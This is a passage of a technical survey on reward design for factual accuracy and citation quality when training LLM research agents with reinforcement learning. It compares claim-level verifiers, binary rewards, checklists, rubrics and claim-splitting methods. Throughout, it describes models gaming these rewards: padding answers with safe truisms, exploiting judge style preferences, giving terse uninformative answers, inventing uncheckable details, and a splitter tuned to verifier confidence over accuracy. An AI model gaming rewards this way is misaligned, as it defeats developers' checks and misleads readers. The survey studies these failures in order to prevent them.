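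The results include no human checks, and VeriScore was used for both the reward and the test, although it ran on different models for each. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the results independently in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* After they retrained the method, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported facts fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used about a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added weights, so the full method could still work as reported. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the model's biographies, and its reward rose with the number of such claims. The reward clearly favors padding, but it may not have caused much of it here, because 36% was at the low end among the long-answer methods they tested.

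### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler reward called Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"). An answer gets 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer once alongside the eight most relevant passages, without splitting it into claims.

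Those passages come from a cache that the researchers built before training. For each question, they searched Google with a reference answer, saved up to ten pages, and dropped the question if they had fewer than three. The writer has no influence over which pages are in the cache.

Their argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that partial credit encourages padding. If one of ten claims is false, precision is 0.9. Adding ten safe truisms raises it to 0.95 without fixing the error. Under the binary reward, both versions get 0, and the writer can improve the score only by correcting or removing the false claim. Small style changes that happen to influence the verifier also earn nothing unless they change the overall verdict.

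They tried three compromises, and the model found a way around each:

- When they turned VeriScore into a pass or fail at 0.5, the score still depended on style and the quality of answers fell.
- When they counted the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the model wrote correct statements that were less relevant.
- When they had the verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10, the model exploited its preference for certain styles.

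With the binary reward, the share of false claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a VeriScore reward. On short questions, where the model could say that it didn't know, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% with the binary reward and to 42.3% with VeriScore. VeriScore also reduced general quality much more. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers to everyday requests, the win rate fell from 54.7% to 53.9% with the binary reward and to 42.2% with VeriScore.

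The model seems to have cut mostly incorrect claims. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When the researchers didn't let it abstain on short questions, it got as many right as before, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer them.

The comparison with VeriScore may overstate the binary reward's advantage. The description of the VeriScore baseline mentions no relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw quality fall when they left that term out. Some of the 12-point drop on AlpacaEval may therefore come from the missing term rather than partial credit.

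Binary RAR can reward a model for saying too little, since an empty answer contradicts nothing and would score 1. The main protection is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. In one experiment with the penalty's weight at 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the weight prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

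All-or-nothing scoring would be harder to apply to a research report. If a report makes 200 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of containing an error the verifier can detect, only 1.8% of reports would get a 1. In a group of eight rollouts, all eight would get 0 about 87% of the time, and the group would provide no training signal for GRPO. A careful report with one slip would score the same as a fabricated one. Developers could apply the binary test to each paragraph instead, but a writer could then offset a false paragraph by adding safe ones.

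### Paying for what an answer should contain

Neither reward measures whether an answer leaves out something important. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a list of facts that the answer should include. They sample eight answers to each question from the base model, split them into claims and check every claim against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and trivia from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

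During training, a verifier marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing. The factual part of the reward then combines three scores:

- Recall is the share of all checklist items that are consistent with the answer.
- Checklist precision is the share of consistent items among those that the answer gets right or contradicts.
- Truthfulness is the average score that the small model gives to the answer's claims.

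The weights that worked best in testing were a quarter for the share of all checklist items an answer gets right, a quarter for the share it gets right among the items it addresses, and a half for truthfulness. Suppose a checklist has ten items. A full answer gets six right, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims average 0.8 for truthfulness. A cautious answer gets two right, contradicts none and omits eight, and its claims average 0.9. The cautious answer scores higher on truthfulness alone, but with the checklist included, the full answer narrowly leads by 0.76 to 0.75.

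The experiments with Qwen2.5-14B give the clearest evidence that a truth-only reward makes answers less informative. On one set of questions from Wikipedia, training on truthfulness alone raised precision from 0.435 to 0.724 but cut recall from 0.661 to 0.369. On two other sets, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's only 37% and 15% of the time. The combined reward raised precision on the Wikipedia questions less, to 0.552, but also raised recall slightly, to 0.681. On the other two sets, the judge preferred the answers of the model trained with it 95% and 66% of the time.

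The checklist contains only facts that the base model already produces, because the aim is to make a model reliably state what it knows. A research agent has to find facts it doesn't know, so a developer training one this way would have to build the checklist from documents, which would make it resemble a rubric.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) addresses the problem with a fixed penalty of 0.6 per claim. A supported claim adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the reward and an unsupported one subtracts 0.6, so the writer should include a claim if it is more than 60% likely to pass. Because the reward is a sum, not an average, cutting a supported claim always lowers it. The whole answer gets −1 if it fails a relevance test, so a writer can't make up for drifting off the question by adding facts. The writer also states a confidence for each claim, which developers can use to drop doubtful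 claims without retraining. On biographies, 65.9% of the model's claims were correct, against 47.1% for the VeriScore-based method, although the two figures come from different ways of extracting claims.

### The VeriScore reward and Binary RAR compared

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with both rewards and tested them on five sets of questions. Their score combines precision with recall, which here means the number of supported claims relative to the number expected in a good answer.

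| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

All-or-nothing scoring has no large advantage in these results. The two rewards finish within a point of each other on every model, and neither makes much difference on the two smaller Qwen models.

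The gains on the Llama models also came from an unexpected source, higher recall. For Llama-3.1-8B, recall rose from 67.7% to about 81% with both rewards, while precision hardly changed, from 62.9% to 63.0% with VeriScore and 62.6% with Binary RAR. The trained models stated more true facts and proportionally more false ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report a 23-point gain in precision for a model of the same size, but with different training questions and a different verifier. Luo and colleagues may also have tuned the two rewards less, since they ran them as baselines for their own method. That method uses VeriScore to label the steps in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then trains the model on answers rewritten to rely on the reliable steps. It beat both rewards on all five models, by 3 to 4 points.

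Retrieved documents raised Qwen3-8B's score on biographies from 39.9 to 84.4, while the paper's training method without documents raised it to 49.7. On another set of questions, the documents added only two points. The paper reports no results for either reward with documents, so it lacks the comparison that matters most for research agents.

### Searching while the model trains

Running a search for every claim in every rollout is slow, and the results vary. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran the searches and checks in parallel, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. The variation is harder to remove. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, measured precision fell by about twenty points, more than it varied between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed.

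A cache like the one for Binary RAR removes much of the variation, because every rollout for a question is checked against the same pages. The cache works best when the developer can predict what an answer will discuss. Two agents researching the same open question may write about different things, and pages collected around one reference answer might cover neither report well.

### When the search finds nothing

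VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support. This is a particular problem for research agents, whose most valuable finding may be on an obscure page that the verifier's search doesn't return. A reward based on the tool log would credit the finding, because the page is in the log.

Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, so when a search finds nothing about a claim, the claim goes unpenalised whether it is true or invented. If a writer makes up the middle name of a minor official, the retrieved pages are unlikely to contradict it. A separate label for unknown claims, as in *DeepResearchEval*, lets a developer choose how to score them, but any score creates an incentive. If a right claim earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an unknown one 0.5, a writer gains by replacing any claim that is less than 50% likely to prove right with one that nobody can check.

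Another remedy is to give the verifier the cited page as well as its own search results. The obscure finding would then have some support, and the verifier could still look for evidence against it. But the shop's claim about migraine would also have some support, so the verifier would need to weigh the sources, not just count them.

### True claims with citations that don't support them

A reward for truth alone gives the writer no reason to cite well. If an agent gives the right date for the parkway's transfer but links to a page about a different road, the claim passes because fresh evidence confirms the date, even though a reader who follows the link won't find it there. *EvidenceRL* (2026) similarly criticizes rewards that score whole answers, because a model can be correct while its reasoning has no support in the evidence. It instead checks each claim for consistency with the evidence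 the model received.

Supporters of fresh evidence can accept this and add a separate citation score, since a developer can run both checks. The developer must then pay for both and decide how to reward a claim when the results differ. For example, if the agent accurately copied a wrong date from Wikipedia, the claim would pass the citation check but fail the check against fresh evidence.

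## The case for scoring whole reports and checking only selected claims

A score that averages over claims gives each claim the same weight, whether the evidence comes from the tool log or a new search. If the evidence supports 198 of a report's 200 claims, the report scores 99%, whether the two unsupported claims are the ages of minor officials or the main conclusion and the figure behind it. A report can also score 99% without answering the question.

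People usually read a report for its answer, coverage and insight. On this view, a reward should grade the whole report, and fact-checking should focus on the few statements where an error would matter. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (StepFun, 2025) applies this rule to human evaluation. Evaluators compare two reports without knowing which system wrote them, and verify only the conclusions and figures that materially affect quality. Checking every figure by hand takes too much labour, and StepFun found the results often unreliable. However, on serious subjects such as news and history, a factual error means automatic rejection.

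Human preferences can also supply the standard. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts chose between pairs of reports on over 5,000 questions, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the request. The researchers then trained a model to write a rubric for each question, rewarding it when the rubric gave the preferred report the higher score. These rubrics predicted experts' choices better than generic ones did. But reviewers had already removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganised citations, so we can learn little from these choices about how experts would weigh good analysis against bad sourcing.

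Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* that long reports rarely have a single reliable verifier, because the qualities that matter depend on the question. A legal question calls for exact references to statutes, while an open-ended one may call for a range of views. This is a good argument against using citation support as the only reward. Support still matters, though, and they include it in their own list of qualities.

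### Grading overall quality

The simplest design gives an LLM judge the question and the report and asks for scores. Yao and colleagues (2026), in *O-Researcher*, trained a 72-billion-parameter agent this way. After fine-tuning it on about 3,500 examples of research by other models, they used GRPO with this reward:

reward = 0.6 × quality + 0.2 × tool use + 0.2 × format

Quality is the average of the judge's scores for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The tool-use term encourages a moderate number of searches and page fetches. Nothing in the formula compares the report with the pages. The results on *DeepResearch Bench* were:

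| Stage | Overall quality | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.4 | 44.3% | 9.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 46.2 | 29.1% | 22.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 32.0% | 26.0 |

The table shows that a report can score well on quality even when most of its citations fail. The final agent beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on quality, 48.5 to 40.7, although 94% of Claude's citations were accurate. The table doesn't show that a quality reward damages citations, because citation accuracy fell during fine-tuning, before the reward had any influence, and recovered slightly during reinforcement learning.

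The main objection to whole-report scoring is that a judge without the fetched pages can't tell whether a sentence is supported. Suppose a report on the Thousand Islands Parkway says that traffic fell by 40% after the transfer, and cites a page that doesn't mention traffic. The judge sees a precise figure with a source and may raise the score for depth. Even human evaluators might do this, since StepFun's guidelines favour specific numbers over general description. Training could then teach the writer to invent such details.

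### Putting the facts into the criteria

Supporters can reply that the judge doesn't need the source page if the criterion already contains the fact. A report can give any date and still meet the criterion "the report discusses the parkway's transfer". If the criterion is instead "the report states that the transfer took place on 8 September 1970", the judge can reject 1972 without opening a page or extracting claims. The judge can also penalise a report that omits the date, which isn't possible when checking only the claims the report makes.

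Someone has to establish the fact first, so in *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu and colleagues collect the evidence before they write the question. A model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, divides it into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, and retrieves documents for each. Another pass turns the narrowest questions into criteria and writes a research question that covers them. Factual criteria come with supporting documents, while logical criteria test comparison or reasoning. Each criterion has a weight, so a central finding can count for more than a minor date.

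A second model then checks that the documents support the criteria and that the question asks for what the criteria test. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on the resulting 9,064 examples matched or surpassed DR Tulu. By the developers' comparison, its reinforcement learning used roughly a thirteenth as much GPU time as DR Tulu's. The two projects also used different hardware and search tools in training, so the criteria may not explain the whole saving.

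StepFun had less success when it asked models to draft rubrics from exemplary reports. Some criteria required the judge to verify data without giving it the correct values, and the scores diverged from human judgments. For training, the company generated the criteria first, then wrote a task to match them, and trained a separate model to apply them. It also stopped giving half marks, because judges and experts agreed least on "partially satisfied". A report now earns credit for a desirable feature only if it fully satisfies the criterion, and loses credit if a fault is even partly present.

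The resulting 32-billion-parameter agent scored 61.4 on ResearchRubrics, a set of research tasks with expert-written criteria, above OpenAI's agent but below Gemini's 63.7. But an earlier version had scored 57 even though human evaluators found its reports fragmented, with piled-up facts instead of analysis. A checklist can therefore have the same weakness as a claim count, because it gives credit for each point but not for how the points fit together. StepFun responded by changing the training data to favour connected paragraphs, which it selected using a judge that compared whole reports.

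### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric tests only what its author anticipated. DR Tulu's "evolving rubrics" add criteria as the agent finds new information or develops new faults. Shao and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes criteria from the results. These remain in use throughout.
2. During training, the policy produces several rollouts for the question. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, and can add up to five more. Positive criteria describe strengths or newly found facts. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying sources word for word to gain citation credit.
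3. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report against every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. A program combines the scores by weight, with negative criteria lowering the total.
4. The program deletes added criteria on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the highest, up to a fixed limit.

Suppose four reports on the parkway receive these scores, and there is room for one added criterion:

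| Added criterion | Scores | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the commission | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Deleted |
| Gives the exact transfer date | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Explains the reason for the transfer | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.22 | Deleted for lack of room |
| Reports the cost of the transfer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Deleted |

The pruning suits GRPO because a criterion that every report satisfies can't distinguish between them. It also deletes criteria that every report fails, though these may describe the information the agent most needs to learn to find. And once a criterion that all reports satisfy is deleted, the agent is no longer penalised if it later stops satisfying it.

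Searching makes the criteria more specific. An LLM classified 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of the evolving ones as stating a particular fact, compared with 22% of those a model wrote from memory. Evolving criteria can also catch unexpected behaviour. In a small experiment on a request for a survey paper, some attempts contained irrelevant Python code, which became less common after the system added a criterion against it.

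The measured benefits are modest. The average score on four benchmarks was 54.7 before this training. After 500 training steps with fixed criteria, it was 56.7 with search and 55.6 without it. Almost all of the gain came from a benchmark on scientific literature, the subject of the training questions. Letting the criteria evolve raised the score by as much as two more points in a longer run. The full reinforcement learning programme raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6, just above OpenAI's agent at 64.9. A branch trained without the citation reward performed about as well as one trained with it.

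DR Tulu's rubric judge receives only the question, the report and one criterion. Page text still affects the score indirectly, because GPT-4.1 is given the search results when it writes new criteria. It could add a criterion against the invented traffic figure. But it writes at most five new criteria for a whole group of reports, so it can't list every unsupported sentence.

### Checking the steps of a puzzle against the log

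The judge that Zhang and colleagues use does see the page text. Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), divides a puzzle into short statements, with a placeholder for each person, place or thing that the agent must identify. For the road question, one might be "E1 is a city famed for its stone buildings", and another "oversight of E2 passed to E0", where E0 is the final answer. The statements stay fixed during training, and scoring takes three steps:

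1. The judge looks in the agent's final message for the name of each hidden entity. A statement fails if any of its entities remains unnamed.
2. A program gathers the text of up to 20 cited pages from the tool log, and the judge decides whether that text fully supports each completed statement.
3. The program links supported statements that share an entity, and counts only those that connect to the final answer.

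The last step prevents an agent from being rewarded for satisfying one clue in isolation. For example, an agent might find a charity in Toronto that funds three hospitals, which satisfies the first clue. The agent gets no reward for finding it unless a supported statement connects the charity to the parkway.

The rubric score is the share of all statements that pass the three steps. C-GRPO, the accompanying training method, divides this by the highest rubric score in the group and computes:

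reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × answer × adjusted rubric score

The answer term is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Suppose two rollouts with right answers satisfy eight and four of ten statements, and a third with a wrong answer satisfies six. Their adjusted scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.75, but their rewards are 1, 0.85 and 0. Satisfying more statements therefore raises the reward only when the final answer is right.

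The next table shows the agents' average accuracy on four tests of difficult web search. The context limit was 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested the agents at both that limit and 128,000 tokens.

| Model size and context limit | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO on answers only | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 22.8 | 27.8 | 32.8 |
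| 4 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 30.3 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| 30 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 29.3 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| 30 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 37.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

C-GRPO beat answer-only training by 5.1 and 8.0 points on the smaller model, and by 2.6 and 6.0 on the larger. With the longer context, answer-only training made both models slightly worse, which fits the earlier finding that it teaches them to stop searching too soon. The connection test seems to matter most. Removing it lowered the smaller model's average with the longer context from 36.6 to 31.9, while removing the requirement to name entities lowered it to 34.3.

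Some of the benefit carried over to report writing. On *DeepResearch Bench*, the larger model scored 42.0 for report quality after C-GRPO and 39.3 after answer-only training. That score covers qualities such as insight and readability, so it doesn't show that the reports became more faithful. CaRR is hard to apply to reports because it needs a question that spells out the requirements for its answer, and a question like "How should Ontario manage its scenic roads?" contains no list of statements to check.

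### Letting the judge search

A judge can also look for evidence while it grades. In the system by Zhu, Cai and colleagues, called SCORE, one model alternates between writing reports and evaluating them. As evaluator, it chooses which qualities matter for the question and how much weight each should have. It can then run searches, look for contradictions and verify citations before it assigns the reward:

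reward = accuracy × (1 + weighted sum of quality scores)

Because the score is multiplied by accuracy, good writing can't compensate for a report the evaluator considers wholly inaccurate. The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested each in two research agents. Overall quality and the share of valid citations rose in all four combinations of model and agent. In the best case, valid citations rose from 36% to 66%, and quality from 32.0 to 35.9. Ordinary GRPO raised valid citations to 52% in the same agent but lowered quality to 30.0.

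These results suggest that whole-report grading can improve citations if the judge can investigate. But they come from small models, and the evaluator's training reward measures whether several reports reach similar conclusions, which can happen because the reports share an error.

Even a judge that searches can verify only some of a report's claims. Supporters can answer that the unchecked sentences matter little, which assumes that the judge selects the sentences that are important to the reader. A general report on the parkway might mention the invented fall in traffic only in passing, but a road planner might have opened the report for that figure.

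## What counts as one claim

Any reward based on checking claims needs a rule for dividing a report into claims, and the same report can score differently under different rules. Suppose a report on an imaginary company includes the sentence "Anna Berg and Erik Dahl founded Larkmoor Robotics in Oslo in 2014, and the company has raised $40 million." The cited page confirms everything except the sum, which it gives as $14 million.

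The sentence scores 0 if the judge treats it as one claim, or 0.5 if the judge also gives half marks. If the judge splits it into five atomic claims (the year, the city, the two founders and the sum), four pass and the sentence scores 0.8. The choice also changes how much the error lowers the whole report's score. The table assumes the report has nine other sentences, each making one supported claim.

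| Unit of checking | Score of the sentence | Score of the report | Gain from correcting the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, no half marks | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sentence, with half marks | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Atomic claims | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

When each sentence is marked only pass or fail, punctuation affects the reward. Moving the sum into its own sentence raises the report's score from 0.90 to 0.91, because ten of eleven sentences now pass, although the sum is still wrong. Scoring atomic claims instead largely removes this effect, because the same five facts are extracted wherever the full stops are.

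### Tags, sentences, paragraphs and atoms

DR Tulu's reward takes its cited claims from tags in the report. Shao and colleagues treat citing as one of the writer's actions, alongside thinking, calling a tool and answering, so the writer sets where each cited claim begins and ends. A program can read the tags without an extraction model, which avoids one source of error. But a tag may contain several facts or only part of one, and training can change where the writer places the tags.

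*DeepFact* treats each sentence as one claim, partly to avoid errors from imperfect splitting. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. But the label doesn't show which part failed, and the verifier may miss the failure. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how evidence that strongly supports two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly reports that when its splitter left a complex statement whole, the verifier sometimes accepted it on partial evidence. The Larkmoor sentence could therefore score 1.

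The legal reward described earlier extracts claims one paragraph at a time, so the extraction model can match "the company" in one sentence to Larkmoor in the sentence before. However, it can also omit a claim or change its meaning. And because every citation in the paragraph counts as evidence for every claim in it, the reward doesn't depend on whether a link is next to the sentence it supports.

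Atomic claims show exactly which fact failed, but it is not obvious when to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence contains one claim about each state, but these could be split again until one of the pieces is "California exists". Pieces this small can fail a check against fetched pages even though they are true, because few pages state them.

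### Putting the context back

Splitting can also remove words that a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. A verifier might reject the seemingly complete atomic claim "John Smith supports government regulations" after finding that Smith opposes regulation in health care, although his opposition there doesn't contradict the original sentence.

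Lost context can also make a false claim pass. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss a text that says Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim leaves out that she is a footballer, evidence about another Ann Jansson can confirm it. Checking against the tool log doesn't prevent this, because if the agent confused the two people and cited the wrong one's page, the shortened claim will still match that page.

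Decontextualisation restores the missing words, but it can also add unnecessary ones. Suppose the claim about the first founder becomes "Anna Berg co-founded Larkmoor Robotics, which has raised $40 million". The $40 million figure is wrong, so two claims now fail instead of one, and the sentence's score drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular" facts. A molecular fact must identify its people and events uniquely, using the details that the largest number of documents would support. "Jason Martin, a rugby player" is better than "Jason Martin, a former North Queensland Cowboys player", because more documents about him are likely to mention the sport than the club. Their method prompts GPT-4 Turbo to check whether several people share the name, then to add a distinguishing detail such as a profession.

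They tested this on a deliberately hard set of 726 claims from machine-written biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic claims, 74.7% for molecular ones and 76.2% for a simple prompt that added context more freely. But in a sample of 25 claims, the simple prompt added unnecessary detail to 56%, compared with 24% for the molecular method. The verifier still accepted most of the unsupported claims, getting only 38.8% of them right with molecular facts, up from 22.4% with atomic ones.

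In a separate experiment on ChatGPT's answers, between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims contained extra facts that could cause a wrong rejection, depending on the prompt. At those rates, a report with 200 claims would have between 3 and 19 such claims.

### Selecting claims that someone could check

Reports also contain advice, opinions and linking sentences that no source could confirm. VeriScore filters these out during extraction, using a single prompt to have a model pick out verifiable content, split it and add context. The model returns a list of claims or "No verifiable claim".

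Metropolitansky and Larson built a more cautious tool, Claimify, which works through an answer one sentence at a time:

1. Selection: a model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable, and removes the parts that aren't.
2. Disambiguation: it looks for words or grammar with more than one meaning. If readers given the context would probably agree on one meaning, it rewrites the sentence accordingly. If not, it drops the sentence, including any clear parts.
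3. Decomposition: it splits what remains into claims that stand alone, and puts inferred context in square brackets.

They compared Claimify with VeriScore and two other extractors, DnD and SAFE, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. All four ran on GPT-4o.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
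| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore rarely extracts a claim that isn't in the text, but it misses 44% of the details that a verifier could check. A reward based on VeriScore ignores those details, so the writer has no incentive to get them right. DnD and SAFE have no instructions for sentences without facts and include most of the unverifiable material in their claims. All four extractors also left out context. For about a fifth of their claims, restoring that context changed the verdict or showed that the evidence didn't support the full statement.

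Claimify drops ambiguous sentences, which makes sense in fact-checking because the checker would otherwise have to guess what the text meant. If a reward used the same rule, the writer could avoid checks by being vague, so a developer might prefer to count ambiguous sentences as unsupported.

Extraction errors may matter less than these figures suggest. *VetScore* (2026), a test of long answers to veterinary questions, checked 120 extractions by hand and found errors in 11. Correcting those 11 changed their scores by an average of 0.07 on the test's scale, or an average of 0.006 across all 120.

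### How splitting affects the verdicts

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, kept the text fixed and changed only how they split it into claims. They used FActScore to score 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models. The methods produced between 20.2 and 43.5 claims per biography, and average scores between 24.1% and 35.3%. The lowest score came from a grammar parser that often garbled the sentences. The methods that prompted a language model to split the text all scored between 33.0% and 35.3%.

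GRPO depends less on the level of the scores than on how reports compare with each other, but the splitter affected the comparison too. Biographies from the Alpaca 65B model scored higher than those from InstructGPT (44.0% to 40.1%) with the method that produced the most claims, but slightly lower (42.8% to 43.2%) with the method that produced the fewest.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that doesn't follow from the sentence it came from. Without this filter, a writer can lose marks for something it never wrote. In their data, filtering raised the average score with FActScore's own splitter from 35.3% to 38.0%.

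These results don't show whether splitting makes the verdicts more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang tested that in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024), using texts with human labels. They split each text, searched for evidence on each piece, and combined the verifier's scores into one verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts. WICE contains single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains whole ChatGPT answers.

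| Texts and verifier | No splitting | VeriScore's splitter | FActScore's finer splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WICE, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| WICE, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Fine splitting helped AlignScore, the weakest verifier, and hurt the stronger ones. Hu and colleagues argue that smaller claims are easier to judge, but that each one adds another chance of a bad split or a poor search result, and a strong verifier gains too little from the easier task to make up for that. Bad splits caused much of the loss on FELM. When a model reviewed and repaired the fine splits, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its result without splitting.

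The harm would probably be smaller in a reward. Hu and colleagues combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which one low score can pull down sharply. If three pieces score 0.95 and the fourth wrongly scores 0.05, the result is 0.17 and the whole text fails. A reward that averages pass-or-fail verdicts would give 0.75 for the same four pieces.

Other studies also find that the benefit depends on the verifier and the evidence:

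- *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller verifiers, at two to four times the cost.
- *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped considerably with claims about numbers. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found the opposite with a method that samples several lines of reasoning, which already covers different aspects of a claim. Some of the questions produced by splitting led the model away from the main point.
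- *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) improved its F1 score by about 0.06 on one dataset when each piece had its own matching evidence. Giving every piece the same evidence as the whole claim made almost no difference.

The last result matters for citation rewards because a citation usually applies to a whole sentence. If the judge splits the sentence but checks each piece against the same page, it may locate the error more precisely without reaching more accurate verdicts.

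### Learning how finely to split

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) chooses the size of claims to suit the verifier. It defines a claim's atomicity as log₂ of the number of facts in it, so a single fact has an atomicity of 0 and a claim with four facts has 2. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident at an atomicity of 0, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident at 2.

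They then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that decides whether to split each claim in two. Its reward is the change in the verifier's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". On claims of two or four facts from Perplexity's answers, the network raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points.

On similar claims from ChatGPT, the verifier's confidence rose but its accuracy generally didn't. For four-fact claims checked with retrieved evidence, accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 80.9–88.7% for the fixed splitters. The network had learned to produce claims that the verifier scored with high confidence, including some that it got wrong. A developer using such a splitter in a reward would need human labels to detect this, and would probably have to retrain the splitter for each new verifier.

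### Easy facts and equal weights

If all claims have equal weight, a writer can offset the wrong funding sum by padding the report with easy facts. Binary RAR's all-or-nothing score was meant to solve this problem. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, demonstrated the problem by fine-tuning two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. They scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without a filter called Core.

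| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2, a model from 2019, easily beat Mistral's normal biographies. Core works between the splitter and the verifier. It limits the share of claims that don't follow from the text, and when one claim implies another it keeps only one of them. It also gives each claim a weight:

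weight = −log P(claim, given only truisms about the subject)

For a biography, the truisms might be that the person exists and breathes. A claim with a probability of 0.99 given those truisms has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core then selects the set of compatible claims with the highest total weight, and only these count towards the score. This also deals with texts that hedge by listing every possibility. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, it can get half marks with an ordinary splitter, but Core keeps the combined claim, which fails.

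Core wouldn't lower the score of the Larkmoor sentence, because none of its five facts is obvious or repeated. A fact can also be hard to guess without being important, such as a founder's middle name. Weighting claims by importance addresses this more directly. *VetScore* weights claims by risk, and *DeepFact* used importance and risk to choose 40 claims per report for its experts to check. If the funding sum had a weight of 4 and the other four facts had a weight of 1 each, the sentence would score 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. But the right weights depend on the reader, and using a model to assign them adds another source of error to the reward.

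### Comparisons and causes drawn from several pages

Suppose a report says that bus use fell in one town after a fare rise but held steady in a neighbouring town that froze its fares, and concludes that the rise probably drove passengers away. One page describes the first town and another describes the second. The sentence splits into four simple facts, all of which the pages support, but neither page contains the conclusion.

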